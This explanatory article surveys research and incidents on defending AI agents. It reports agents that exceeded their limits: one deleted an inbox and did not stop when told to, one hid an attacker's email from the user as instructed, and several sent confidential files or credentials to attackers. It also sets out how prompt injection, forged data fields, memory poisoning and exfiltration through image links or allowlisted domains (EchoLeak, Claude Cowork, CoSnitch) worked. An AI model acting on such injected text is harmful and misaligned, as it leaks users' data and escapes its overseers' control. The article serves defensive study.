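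OpenClaw now offers part of this protection. By default, it doesn't accept private Discord messages from unknown users and asks them to pair with the agent first, according to OpenClaw's *Discord access control*. The unknown sender receives only a code, and OpenClaw doesn't process the message, as its *Security and access control* explains for other messaging apps with the same setting. But this rule covers only who may talk to the agent. In the study, many people were supposed to talk to Ash, so Ash also needed a rule about which of them could order it to delete its files.

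*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that could supply that second rule. Each user has a secret key and a role, such as owner, member or guest. The user's software signs every message with the key, and the gateway, which runs on a separate machine, checks the signature. Each tool call must carry the identifier of the latest verified message, and the gateway decides whether that user may make the call. A guest who uses the name "Chris" still has only a guest's permissions. But if the real Chris asks the agent to read mail and an email deceives it, the resulting call carries the identifier of Chris's message. The gateway can identify whose session the call belongs to but not whose words led to it.

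Software can make the same mistake as Ash. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) reports that OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7 matched Discord users against an allowlist by display name, so an attacker could gain access by copying a name on the list. Ash caught the impostor in one of the two channels, but code that compares the wrong field makes the same error every time. OpenClaw's current documentation recommends permanent IDs and lists name matching as off by default.

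### Asking the account under suspicion

A permanent ID doesn't help if a thief takes over the owner's account, because the thief then has the right ID. In their fifteenth case, Shapira and colleagues tested how agents would respond to a report of such a theft. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from the researcher's own address and claimed to be their owner, Andy. The researcher said that an impostor had stolen Andy's credentials and now controlled Andy's email and Discord accounts, and told the agents to ignore the impostor.

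Both agents correctly identified the email as social engineering and refused to comply. They then asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy replied, "I am still me, your creator," and they accepted this as proof. But if Andy's Discord account had been stolen, as reported, the thief would have received the question and could have given the same answer.

Bayes' rule shows why the reply was worthless as evidence. If "stolen" means that a thief controls the account, then

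odds of stolen after the reply = odds before × P(reply | stolen) / P(reply | not stolen).

A thief and the real owner would both almost certainly say all was well, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds don't change. If the agents had started with a 10 percent probability that the account was stolen, they should have stayed at 10 percent. Suppose instead that someone had called Andy on a number stored earlier, and that the person who answered would say all was well in 98 percent of cases without a theft and 2 percent of cases with one. Hearing that all was well would then reduce the probability from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent.

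Doug and Mira also treated each other's agreement as extra support, although both relied on Andy's Discord account. Having more agents ask that account the same question would have added no information. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* recommends that two people approve any large transaction, each verifying it independently through another channel.

The agents correctly concluded that the email was false, but they would probably have behaved the same way if it had been true. When the researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, Doug objected that accepting them would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". Shapira and colleagues consider this reasoning sound but point out that an owner who has really lost their accounts would have no way to regain the agent's trust. Meanwhile, the thief could keep giving the agent orders.

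Neither agent could fix this by being more skeptical, because neither had a trustworthy channel. The owner could have registered one during setup, such as a phone number or a key stored separately from Discord and email. With signed messages like those in *aiAuthZ*, a thief who had only the Discord password couldn't give orders as the owner, and Andy could still use the key to prove who was asking. An owner who has also lost the key needs another recovery method, such as confirmation from two colleagues named in advance.

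Every recovery method gives attackers another way in, so it has to be at least as hard to abuse as the normal login. After a report of theft, software could suspend deletions and changes of ownership until someone completes the recovery. This would limit what a thief could do, but it would let a stranger interrupt the agent's work with a false report. Suspending only the most damaging actions would make false reports less disruptive.

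### When the agent has the right information

The agents in these cases lacked reliable information about who was asking. In Boots's October 2026 experiment, the agents had that information. Software authenticated every service, stored the factual records and the user's permissions, and showed the agents the relevant records and permissions. The agents prepared briefs about a fictional event or resource. One coordinated the work, and others handled research, verification and publishing. All of them used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters, but each had its own conversation history.

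In the attacks, another agent tried to make the coordinating agent go beyond its task, for example by releasing a brief without the user's approval. A permission gateway checked each of the agent's requests before any action was taken, so Boots recorded the requests separately from the actions that followed. The experiment had 1,260 episodes: 480 on claims of authority, 240 on appeals to an earlier agreement, 480 on defenses, and 60 on attackers that adapted to the agent's replies.

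The clearest result concerns appeals to an earlier agreement. The coordinating agent first agreed to prepare a brief with citations and to have the evidence reviewed. The attacker then asked for an external release, either asking the agent to consider the proposal "on its merits" or citing the earlier agreement as a reason to proceed. The agreement, the proposal and the user's permissions were the same in both versions of the message.

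The agent made an unauthorized request in 26 of 60 episodes (43.3 percent) when the message left out the appeal and in 58 of 60 (96.7 percent) when the message included it. In 32 of the 60 matched pairs, the agent made an unauthorized request only with the appeal, and the reverse never happened. Its final decisions about the facts were correct and supported in every episode, so better fact-checking wouldn't have prevented these requests.

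Because the pairs differed only in this wording, the wording caused the increase. But the experiment can't establish that the model responds to commitments as people do. The neutral version included an invitation to evaluate the proposal, and removing it may account for part of the effect. Boots also acknowledges that the appeal may have made the message read more like an instruction. Tests with other phrasings would help separate these explanations.

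In a control condition with no earlier agreement, the agent made unauthorized requests in all 60 episodes. The limited agreement may therefore have made the agent more careful, and the appeal may then have cancelled most of that benefit. Boots doesn't draw this conclusion, because the control also changed the rest of the conversation history.

Claims of authority had no measurable effect, but this doesn't show that the model resists them. In tests of missing evidence, the agent never marked an unsupported claim as verified, whether or not the attacker claimed authority. In tests of missing permission, it made an unauthorized request in every episode, with or without a claim of authority, so the claim couldn't have raised the failure rate.

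### Provenance and permission checks

Boots then compared three ways of informing the agent. Every version authenticated the other services and showed the agent the user's current permissions. One version added provenance, a record of where each claim came from and which reports it had passed through. Another gave the agent checks of whether trusted records supported each claim, and instructions to check the evidence and the scope of the user's permission.

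| What the agent received | Episodes with an unauthorized request |
| --- | --- |
| Authenticated identities and current permissions | 38 of 80 (47.5%) |
| The same, with provenance | 61 of 80 (76.25%) |
| The same, with evidence and scope checks | 12 of 80 (15%) |

Showing provenance made the agent's behavior worse. Boots doesn't know why, and the model's own explanations can't establish the cause. Perhaps a visible chain of genuine services makes a request look better supported, although it doesn't show whether the user approved the release. CaMeL and FIDES also use provenance, but they give it to ordinary code that applies a fixed rule. Boots's result concerns provenance that a model has to interpret, so it isn't evidence against those designs.

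The evidence and scope checks helped a great deal, and the agent still completed all 80 tasks in which nobody attacked it, including 40 that required an approved action. By Boots's conservative estimate, the checks could have reduced the completion rate by at most about 4.6 percentage points. They worked much better on resource briefs, where the agent still made unauthorized requests in 2.5 percent of attacks, than on event briefs, where it did so in 27.5 percent.

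The experiment can't show which part of this package helped, because Boots added the evidence checks and the instructions together. Every version included authentication and every service was genuine, so it also can't show whether authentication made the agent more trusting or how the agent would respond to an impostor. The episodes were variations on two fictional tasks, run with a single small model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would fail. And because the software supplied the records directly, the agent never had to choose whom to call, so the experiment tests what an agent does with a correct answer but not whether it would obtain one.

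Larger models can also give identity too much weight. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of cases that looked identical to the agent, although a claim was true in one and false in the other. When the claim came from an authenticated source with delegated authority, Claude and Nemotron, an Nvidia model, chose the protected action more often. The increase was 33 to 42 percentage points in the false cases and similar in the true cases, so authentication made the models more willing to act without helping them tell true claims from false ones.

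The effect varies by model. In a separate experiment with a verified identity but no delegated authority, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude never chose the protected action when the claim was false, and Llama 4 Maverick chose it in 98.3 percent of cases, with or without the identity. Nemotron's rate fell from 50 percent to zero with the identity, but it also acted less often when the claim was true, so it became more cautious but no more accurate.

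Models may also use an identity label to decide which agent to put in charge. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested systems in which a coordinating model assigns work to four other agents, one of which has a harmful goal. Each agent has a label that an attacker can fake, such as its model family. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the coordinator obtained the harmful agent's response. When another agent's evidence contradicted that response, the coordinator still acted on the response in 72 percent of cases on average. Of the three defenses they tested, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Making the coordinator verify before acting helped only when the surrounding software returned enough evidence.

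### Several sources with one origin

An agent that can't call the supposed source might ask several other services instead. This helps only if their answers are based on separate evidence. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, November 2026) followed up the earlier experiment with 1,080 more trials on the same model and the same kinds of task. In some trials several services published reports based on one unsupported source, and in others a single service published all the reports.

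The agents marked unsupported claims as verified 78.3 percent of the time with several publishers and 75.0 percent with one, a difference that chance could explain. They therefore showed no clear tendency to mistake repetition for independent confirmation. But they accepted unsupported claims so often in both cases that the result is little reason to trust their judgment.

The follow-up also examined what happens after someone discovers the error. A callback may establish that the team lead's address never changed, but by then other agents may have copied the false address into their own reports. Boots compared a general correction with one that named the reports relying on the bad source. The same share of agents received a notice in both conditions, but the specific correction reduced the share of invalid decisions that remained from 14.4 to 8.1 percent. It also increased the number of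 repaired reports from 16 to 36 out of 63, which still left 27 unrepaired.

This experiment did not show that rechecking the scope of the user's permission gives any protection. The difference from the October result may come from the new setting or from the way Boots combined the earlier checks, so it is unclear how much a model gains from checking scope itself.

### What a permission gateway adds

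The gateway blocked every unauthorized request in both of Boots's experiments, including those in the 58 October episodes where an appeal to an earlier agreement had persuaded the agent. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with larger models. When the proof of authorization was invalid, Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1 percent of trials and Llama in 54.2 percent, and the gateway blocked all of these requests.

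The gateways are reference monitors, like the ones in CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, so these zeros follow from their design and should hold for any model as long as every request goes through a gateway. The model's judgment still matters, because an agent that keeps making forbidden requests may also misuse the actions it is allowed to take.

A gateway also can't tell whether an approval rests on a true claim. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has really approved. If an attacker controls the account of the one person who signs approvals, the attacker can produce a valid signature, and the gateway will allow the payment. Requiring more signatures makes this harder. Zhu and colleagues define the "authority cut" of an action *x* as the size of the smallest group whose signatures are enough to authorize it:

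κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|, taken over all groups *Q* that may authorize *x*.

The authority cut is 1 if one signature is enough and 2 if the rule requires any two of three people. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking over each person's signing key, independently of the others. With one signer, the attacker can forge an approval 5 percent of the time. With a two-of-three rule, the probability is

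3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent.

The improvement disappears if the three keys are in the same mailbox, since one break-in then gives an attacker all three. Doug and Mira had this problem when they both relied on Andy's Discord account. Zhu and colleagues also assume that honest signers don't endorse unsupported claims. If the signer is a person clicking an approval prompt, the protection depends on whether that person checks the claim first.

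## Does asking a person to approve actions close the gap?

A user often knows things that no permission rule or model can work out, such as whether a meeting took place. Asking the user before an agent acts can therefore stop some attacks that get past both the software and the model. But in a 2026 test, people caught only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands that appeared among routine approval prompts. Clearer prompts helped in another experiment, although people still approved about a quarter of the harmful actions.

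### Why software asks the user

Some tasks require an agent to act on a stranger's words. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. Even if FIDES limits the email's influence on whether to create an entry, the time and place still come from the sender. The agent can't complete the task if it refuses these details, but accepting them all would let strangers write to the calendar.

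Many designs, including CaMeL and Progent, leave such decisions to the user. Narisetty and colleagues warn that asking the user brings back human judgment, which an attacker can target. Nobody has a general account of which of these tasks an agent can do securely, and Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for such defenses.

Wang, Li and Tian argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that an agent with a better model would still have to ask the user about facts and preferences the user left out. They found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during tasks as of April 2026.

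### From the tool call to the click

Ordinary code has to trigger the approval request, because code can hold back a tool call until someone clicks a button, whereas an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and didn't stop when told to.

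Agent products differ widely in when they ask for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no such settings and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had chosen "Needs approval" for that tool. A user with that setting could wrongly believe that a person had to approve every action.

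The wording of an approval prompt can come from the agent or from the tool call. Suppose an email has convinced the agent that the team lead has a new address. If the agent writes the prompt, the user may see "Send the summary to the team lead?", which repeats the false claim. If software copies the recipient from the tool call, the user sees the address and may notice it is unfamiliar.

An approval prompt can show the exact command and still not give the user enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that prompts showing a command but not its effect on the user's files contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

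Researchers have shown that approval text can mislead the people who read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that software take the approval details from its own record of the tool call, and check again if those details change after the person reviews them.

### Attention falls as prompts multiply

Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 percent by August. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't accept everything.

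Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the real command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one, which never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

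This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. But about five in six testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product.

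People describe themselves as more careful than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, and 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time.

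Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of its 290 incidents partly to automatic approval of this kind.

### Relying on a deceived agent's account

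A person who reads every approval prompt may still know about an action only from the agent's description. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how often people notice that a compromised agent is deceiving them. They had 303 participants do realistic jobs with an agent's help. In one, a note hidden in a résumé biased the agent's hiring advice. In another, a malicious email made a mail assistant leak private data and delete the evidence.

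Participants noticed a risk 8.6 percent of the time when the only warning was a static disclaimer, 20 percent with a permanent reminder on the screen, and 25 percent with an alert that interrupted their work. Alerts helped most when the agent's work was easy to check. Compared with the disclaimer, they raised the rate from 9.8 to 50 percent in a search task, but only from 9.3 to 15 percent in the email task.

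Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. The percentages show how little people notice when an agent is their main source of information, but they don't measure how well approval prompts perform, because these participants were using the agent's work rather than approving individual tool calls.

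### Clearer prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested whether giving reviewers better information helps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

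Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
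| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version shows the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the difference could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form.

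The participants also saw far more harmful requests than a real user would, which probably kept them alert. Reading 50 prompts at 33 seconds each would take almost half an hour, so detailed prompts are practical only if there are few of them.

### Fewer prompts

A sandbox can remove many routine approval prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, describes one for Claude Code that limits which files a command can change and which servers it can contact. Claude Code runs commands freely within these limits and prompts the user only when a command needs to go beyond them. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut the number of prompts by 84 percent.

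The sandbox has to be restrictive enough to make up for the approval prompts it removes. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read. Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands, and the built-in file tools run outside it.

Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter in Yan's experiment. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people with no software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks.

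| How permissions worked | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most decisions. They then approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent among people who decided on every action. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm this.

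The study involved no attacker, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. For example, most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to show how people behave after weeks of prompts.

### Letting a model approve

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode, which replaces most approval questions with automated approval, the default in Claude Code. Claude Code reads files and edits the current project without asking, since the user can review the edits afterward. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands, before they run. It receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content that tools return. Instructions in a malicious email therefore don't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't persuade it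 to approve an action. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and stopped only six of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, or 89.6 percent. The testers caught only 5 percent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked.

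The classifier did worse on real mistakes. In the March tests, it missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent in Boots's experiment made a similar error when it treated an earlier agreement as permission to publish.

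Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. The attacks had also been optimized against an older Claude model, not against auto mode. Automated review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.0 to 5.8 percent.

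### Rare and irreversible actions

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiments mostly tested quick decisions in sessions with many prompts, so they may underestimate how carefully someone would consider a single request to delete a customer database. Mistakenly approving such a request could also do far more harm than a minute's delay to check it. For actions that are easy to undo, a backup or version history can limit the damage without interrupting anyone.

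Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when harmful requests are rare, because a person who has approved hundreds of legitimate requests may stop expecting a harmful one. Asking for approval only when an action is irreversible reduces the number of requests, but almost all the remaining ones will still be legitimate.

For the email assistant, software could allow messages to known contacts and ask the user only before a confidential file goes to a new address. The prompt would show the file, the full address and the email that supplied it. The user may not recognize the address either but, unlike the assistant, can call the team lead. Li and colleagues found that alerts work best when checking is easy, so the prompt could include the phone number the company already had on file.

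## Can an attack succeed when every defense works as designed?

It can. In January 2026 a security company got an Anthropic agent to send a user's confidential file to a stranger, while the agent's sandbox blocked everything it was supposed to block. In such cases, though, the agent's own judgment has usually failed first, and that judgment is also a defense. The known cases come almost entirely from researchers, so they can't show how common the problem is.

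### Permitted actions with a harmful purpose

Most software controls check what an action is without information about its purpose. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) gives an example with Jira, a program that teams use to track their work. A company automatically copies support requests from the public into Jira as tickets, and an employee uses an assistant to look through them. An attacker submits a request that asks for login tokens to be copied into a comment on the ticket. The assistant finds some and posts them in the comment, which the public can read.

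Posting comments is part of the assistant's job, so a rule that allows comments will allow this one too, unless it also checks what the comment contains and who can read it. A sandbox doesn't help if the tokens are already inside it, because the comment leaves by an approved route. FIDES could block the comment because the public isn't allowed to read the tokens, but only if somebody had labeled the tokens correctly.

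The article uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes such leaks possible: sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that lacks any one of the three is much safer. Outside communication is hard to remove because even loading a picture from a website sends that site a request whose address can carry data.

The article therefore recommends dividing the work. One session might research a problem on the web, without access to private code, and write its findings to a document. A person then reads the document before another session uses it to change the code. This division is a software control, but it relies on that person to notice anything malicious in the document.

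### False data that gives no orders

An injection can imitate data the agent has good reason to trust instead of giving it instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied such injections in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. When a mail tool passes an email to an agent, it puts the sender's address, which the mail system supplies, in one field and the message in another. An attacker can write a message that looks to the model like two emails, the second from a trusted colleague.

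Choi and colleagues found that models could misread the data's structure even when the tool had correctly marked the attacker's punctuation as plain text. Ordinary software would not make this mistake, because it follows exact rules about where a field ends, whereas a model only estimates the boundary.

The difference from an ordinary injection can be written in symbols. Let *I* be the user's instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of *U*. An instruction injection succeeds if the model behaves as though *A* belonged to *I*. A data injection succeeds if the model behaves as though *A* belonged to *T*:

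Model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ Model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*).

In a data injection, the agent keeps working on the user's task but relies on false facts, so a defense that looks for foreign instructions finds none. Against agents with strong published defenses, instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time, while data injections succeeded 50 percent of the time in the worst case. The attack also worked on commercial products. In one case, a coding agent ran a harmful command because a comment seemed to come from the project's maintainer.

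These attacks resemble the email forgeries that Chen, Paxson and Jiang found, in which a server checked one address and the mail program displayed another. The mail tool keeps the fields separate, and the model is right to trust a colleague more than a stranger. But the model relies on that separation, which the tool guarantees only to other software. Code that reads the real sender field would still get the right address, so a policy check based on that field would work even when the model was mistaken about the sender.

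### Harm through the answer alone

Some attacks need no harmful tool call. Suppose a user asks the email assistant for a supplier's current bank details, and the assistant repeats an account number from a criminal's email. The assistant has only read mail, which the user asked it to do. The user then makes the payment on the bank's website, and the bank correctly identifies its customer.

A monitor that checks tool calls can't prevent this. Narisetty and colleagues call it a content failure when a chatbot says something harmful and an authorization failure when an agent does something harmful. The designs they compare, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, deal with authorization.

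The remaining protection is the reader's judgment, but readers often have little evidence that something is wrong, as with the biased hiring advice in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

A misleading answer can also defeat another defense. The United Nations University describes CoSnitch, a flaw in the personal version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. The instructions could make Copilot withhold information or describe real security warnings as harmless. A user who asked Copilot about a warning might then dismiss it, even though the warning system had worked.

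Software can at least show the user where a claim came from. A user who sees that the new account number came from an unfamiliar address has a reason to call the supplier. Ordinary code has to show the source, because an attacker may persuade the model to leave it out.

### Conversation that becomes policy

An agent can give text more authority after saving it than when the text first arrived. In the CoSnitch attack, a user only had to ask Copilot to summarize a web page. Copilot then saved the attacker's instructions in the user's memory profile, where they remained even after the user changed passwords, signed out or switched devices. Changing a password locks out an intruder who has stolen it, but this attacker no longer needed access. The security company Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on August 18, 2026.

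Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists other places where an injection could persist, such as project instruction files and the stored state of scheduled agents. The agent reloads this content every time it starts. Anthropic also warns about systems in which one agent reports to another. If the receiving agent trusts the other agent's report more than a raw web page, an injection gains credibility when the first agent passes it along.

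Neither kind of defense has an obvious chance to stop the attack. When the agent saves the text, the text may look like a harmless preference, and the permission check passes because the agent is allowed to write to its own memory. When the agent loads the text later, it no longer appears to come from a stranger. Biba's rules would prevent this, because an agent that had read a stranger's page could not write to the memory that guides its later work. But those rules would also stop an assistant from remembering a useful fact from an email.

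Companies have already tried to plant such text. Automation Switch's *How AI agent memory gets poisoned* reports that Microsoft observed 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies over 60 days in early 2026. The figure doesn't show how many attempts worked.

### How to classify a real case

Testing each defense against its stated purpose is a practical way to tell a single-layer failure from an interface failure, in which every defense does its own job. A filter that is supposed to remove outside links would fail the test if it missed one. An allowlist that permits traffic to an approved address would pass, even if the traffic carried stolen files. Fixing the allowlist means changing what it is supposed to check.

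Five public cases show how this works in practice. Two come from outside researchers who attacked commercial products, one from researchers who tested six products together, one from a company's exercise on its own staff, and one from a laboratory study.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, discovered it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. Aim Labs described the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). A later case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), matched each step of the attack to the defense it got past.

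The attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. It followed the email's instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information out without a click.

Four defenses stood in the way:

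- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections. The email never mentioned AI and seemed to address its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognize every valid way of writing one.
- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other websites on request, so it relayed the data to the attacker.
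- Copilot could name the emails behind an answer, which would have given the employee a chance to notice the stranger's message. The email asked the reader not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

The classifier and the link filter failed, but the browser's list worked as designed. The failure there was at the interface between two pieces of software. The list limited which servers the browser contacted, but its protection depended on those servers not forwarding requests elsewhere, which the Teams service did not guarantee.

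A similar problem arose between software and people because Copilot's answer didn't name the email as a source. The employee could judge the answer only with information from Copilot, which the email had already manipulated. If ordinary code had listed every email that Copilot retrieved, the list would have included the attacker's email despite its request that Copilot not mention it.

Ravia compares Copilot to a program that uses its high privileges on behalf of someone with few. This is Hardy's confused deputy again. Someone outside the company could send an email that controlled how Copilot used data the sender had no right to see.

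Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the relevant kinds of links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft added options to restrict external communication. They also recommend separating outside email from internal documents. That would address the cause more directly, but Copilot might then ignore information the user needs.

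Any one of several fixes would have stopped this attack, which supports layering defenses. The attackers had to get past every defense, and they spent some time looking for a way past the last one. An earlier version used a different Microsoft service and worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site.

### The approved domain in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has selected. The machine blocks most network traffic, but Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address is on the machine's allowlist.

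Two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use that address. A user gave Cowork a document that contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork used the key to upload one of the user's confidential files through the approved address to the attacker's account. It never asked the user to approve the upload.

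The virtual machine confined the code, the allowlist permitted traffic to an approved destination, and Anthropic's server stored a file for someone with a valid key. Anthropic wrote that the "sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The allowlist could protect the data only if anything sent to Anthropic stayed with the user, which the server never guaranteed. Anthropic now recommends treating each address on an allowlist as permission to use every function available there.

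The human-style defenses did fail. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked files in a similar test. Anthropic had told users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection. This was a weak defense because the injected instructions were practically invisible and the upload needed no approval. PromptArmor quotes Willison as saying it is unfair to expect people who aren't programmers to watch for such actions.

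Anthropic's fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that checks where requests come from by accepting only those with the current session's token. It rejects the attacker's key even though the key is valid. The proxy has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request.

PromptArmor adds that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. The case is both an interface failure and an example of a company releasing a product with a known flaw.

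Cowork's virtual machine also weakened a defense that many companies already had. Security software on an employee's computer tracks what programs do, but the isolation that contained the agent also kept this software from tracking activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs afterward, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### A prompt pasted by an employee

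In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff by emailing an employee a prompt for Claude Code and asking them to run it, as a colleague might. The prompt was mostly routine setup tasks, but it included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

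For comparison, Anthropic reports that single injection attempts against Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time in a test by Gray Swan. The tests differed in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one cause. But Anthropic offers a plausible explanation, which is that Claude's defenses check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

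The model relied on the employee to check the prompt, but nothing ensured that the employee did. CaMeL and FIDES rely on the user in the same way, because they treat everything the user types as trusted. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack, such as keeping the credentials out of its reach and blocking the outgoing request.

After the exercise, staff shared the prompt that had worked on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a distinctive piece of text to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

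### An editable constitution

The tenth case in *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, shows how an agent can adopt a stranger's text as its own rules. A researcher who didn't own the agent, Ash, suggested that the two of them write a constitution for its Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the researcher could change it at any time.

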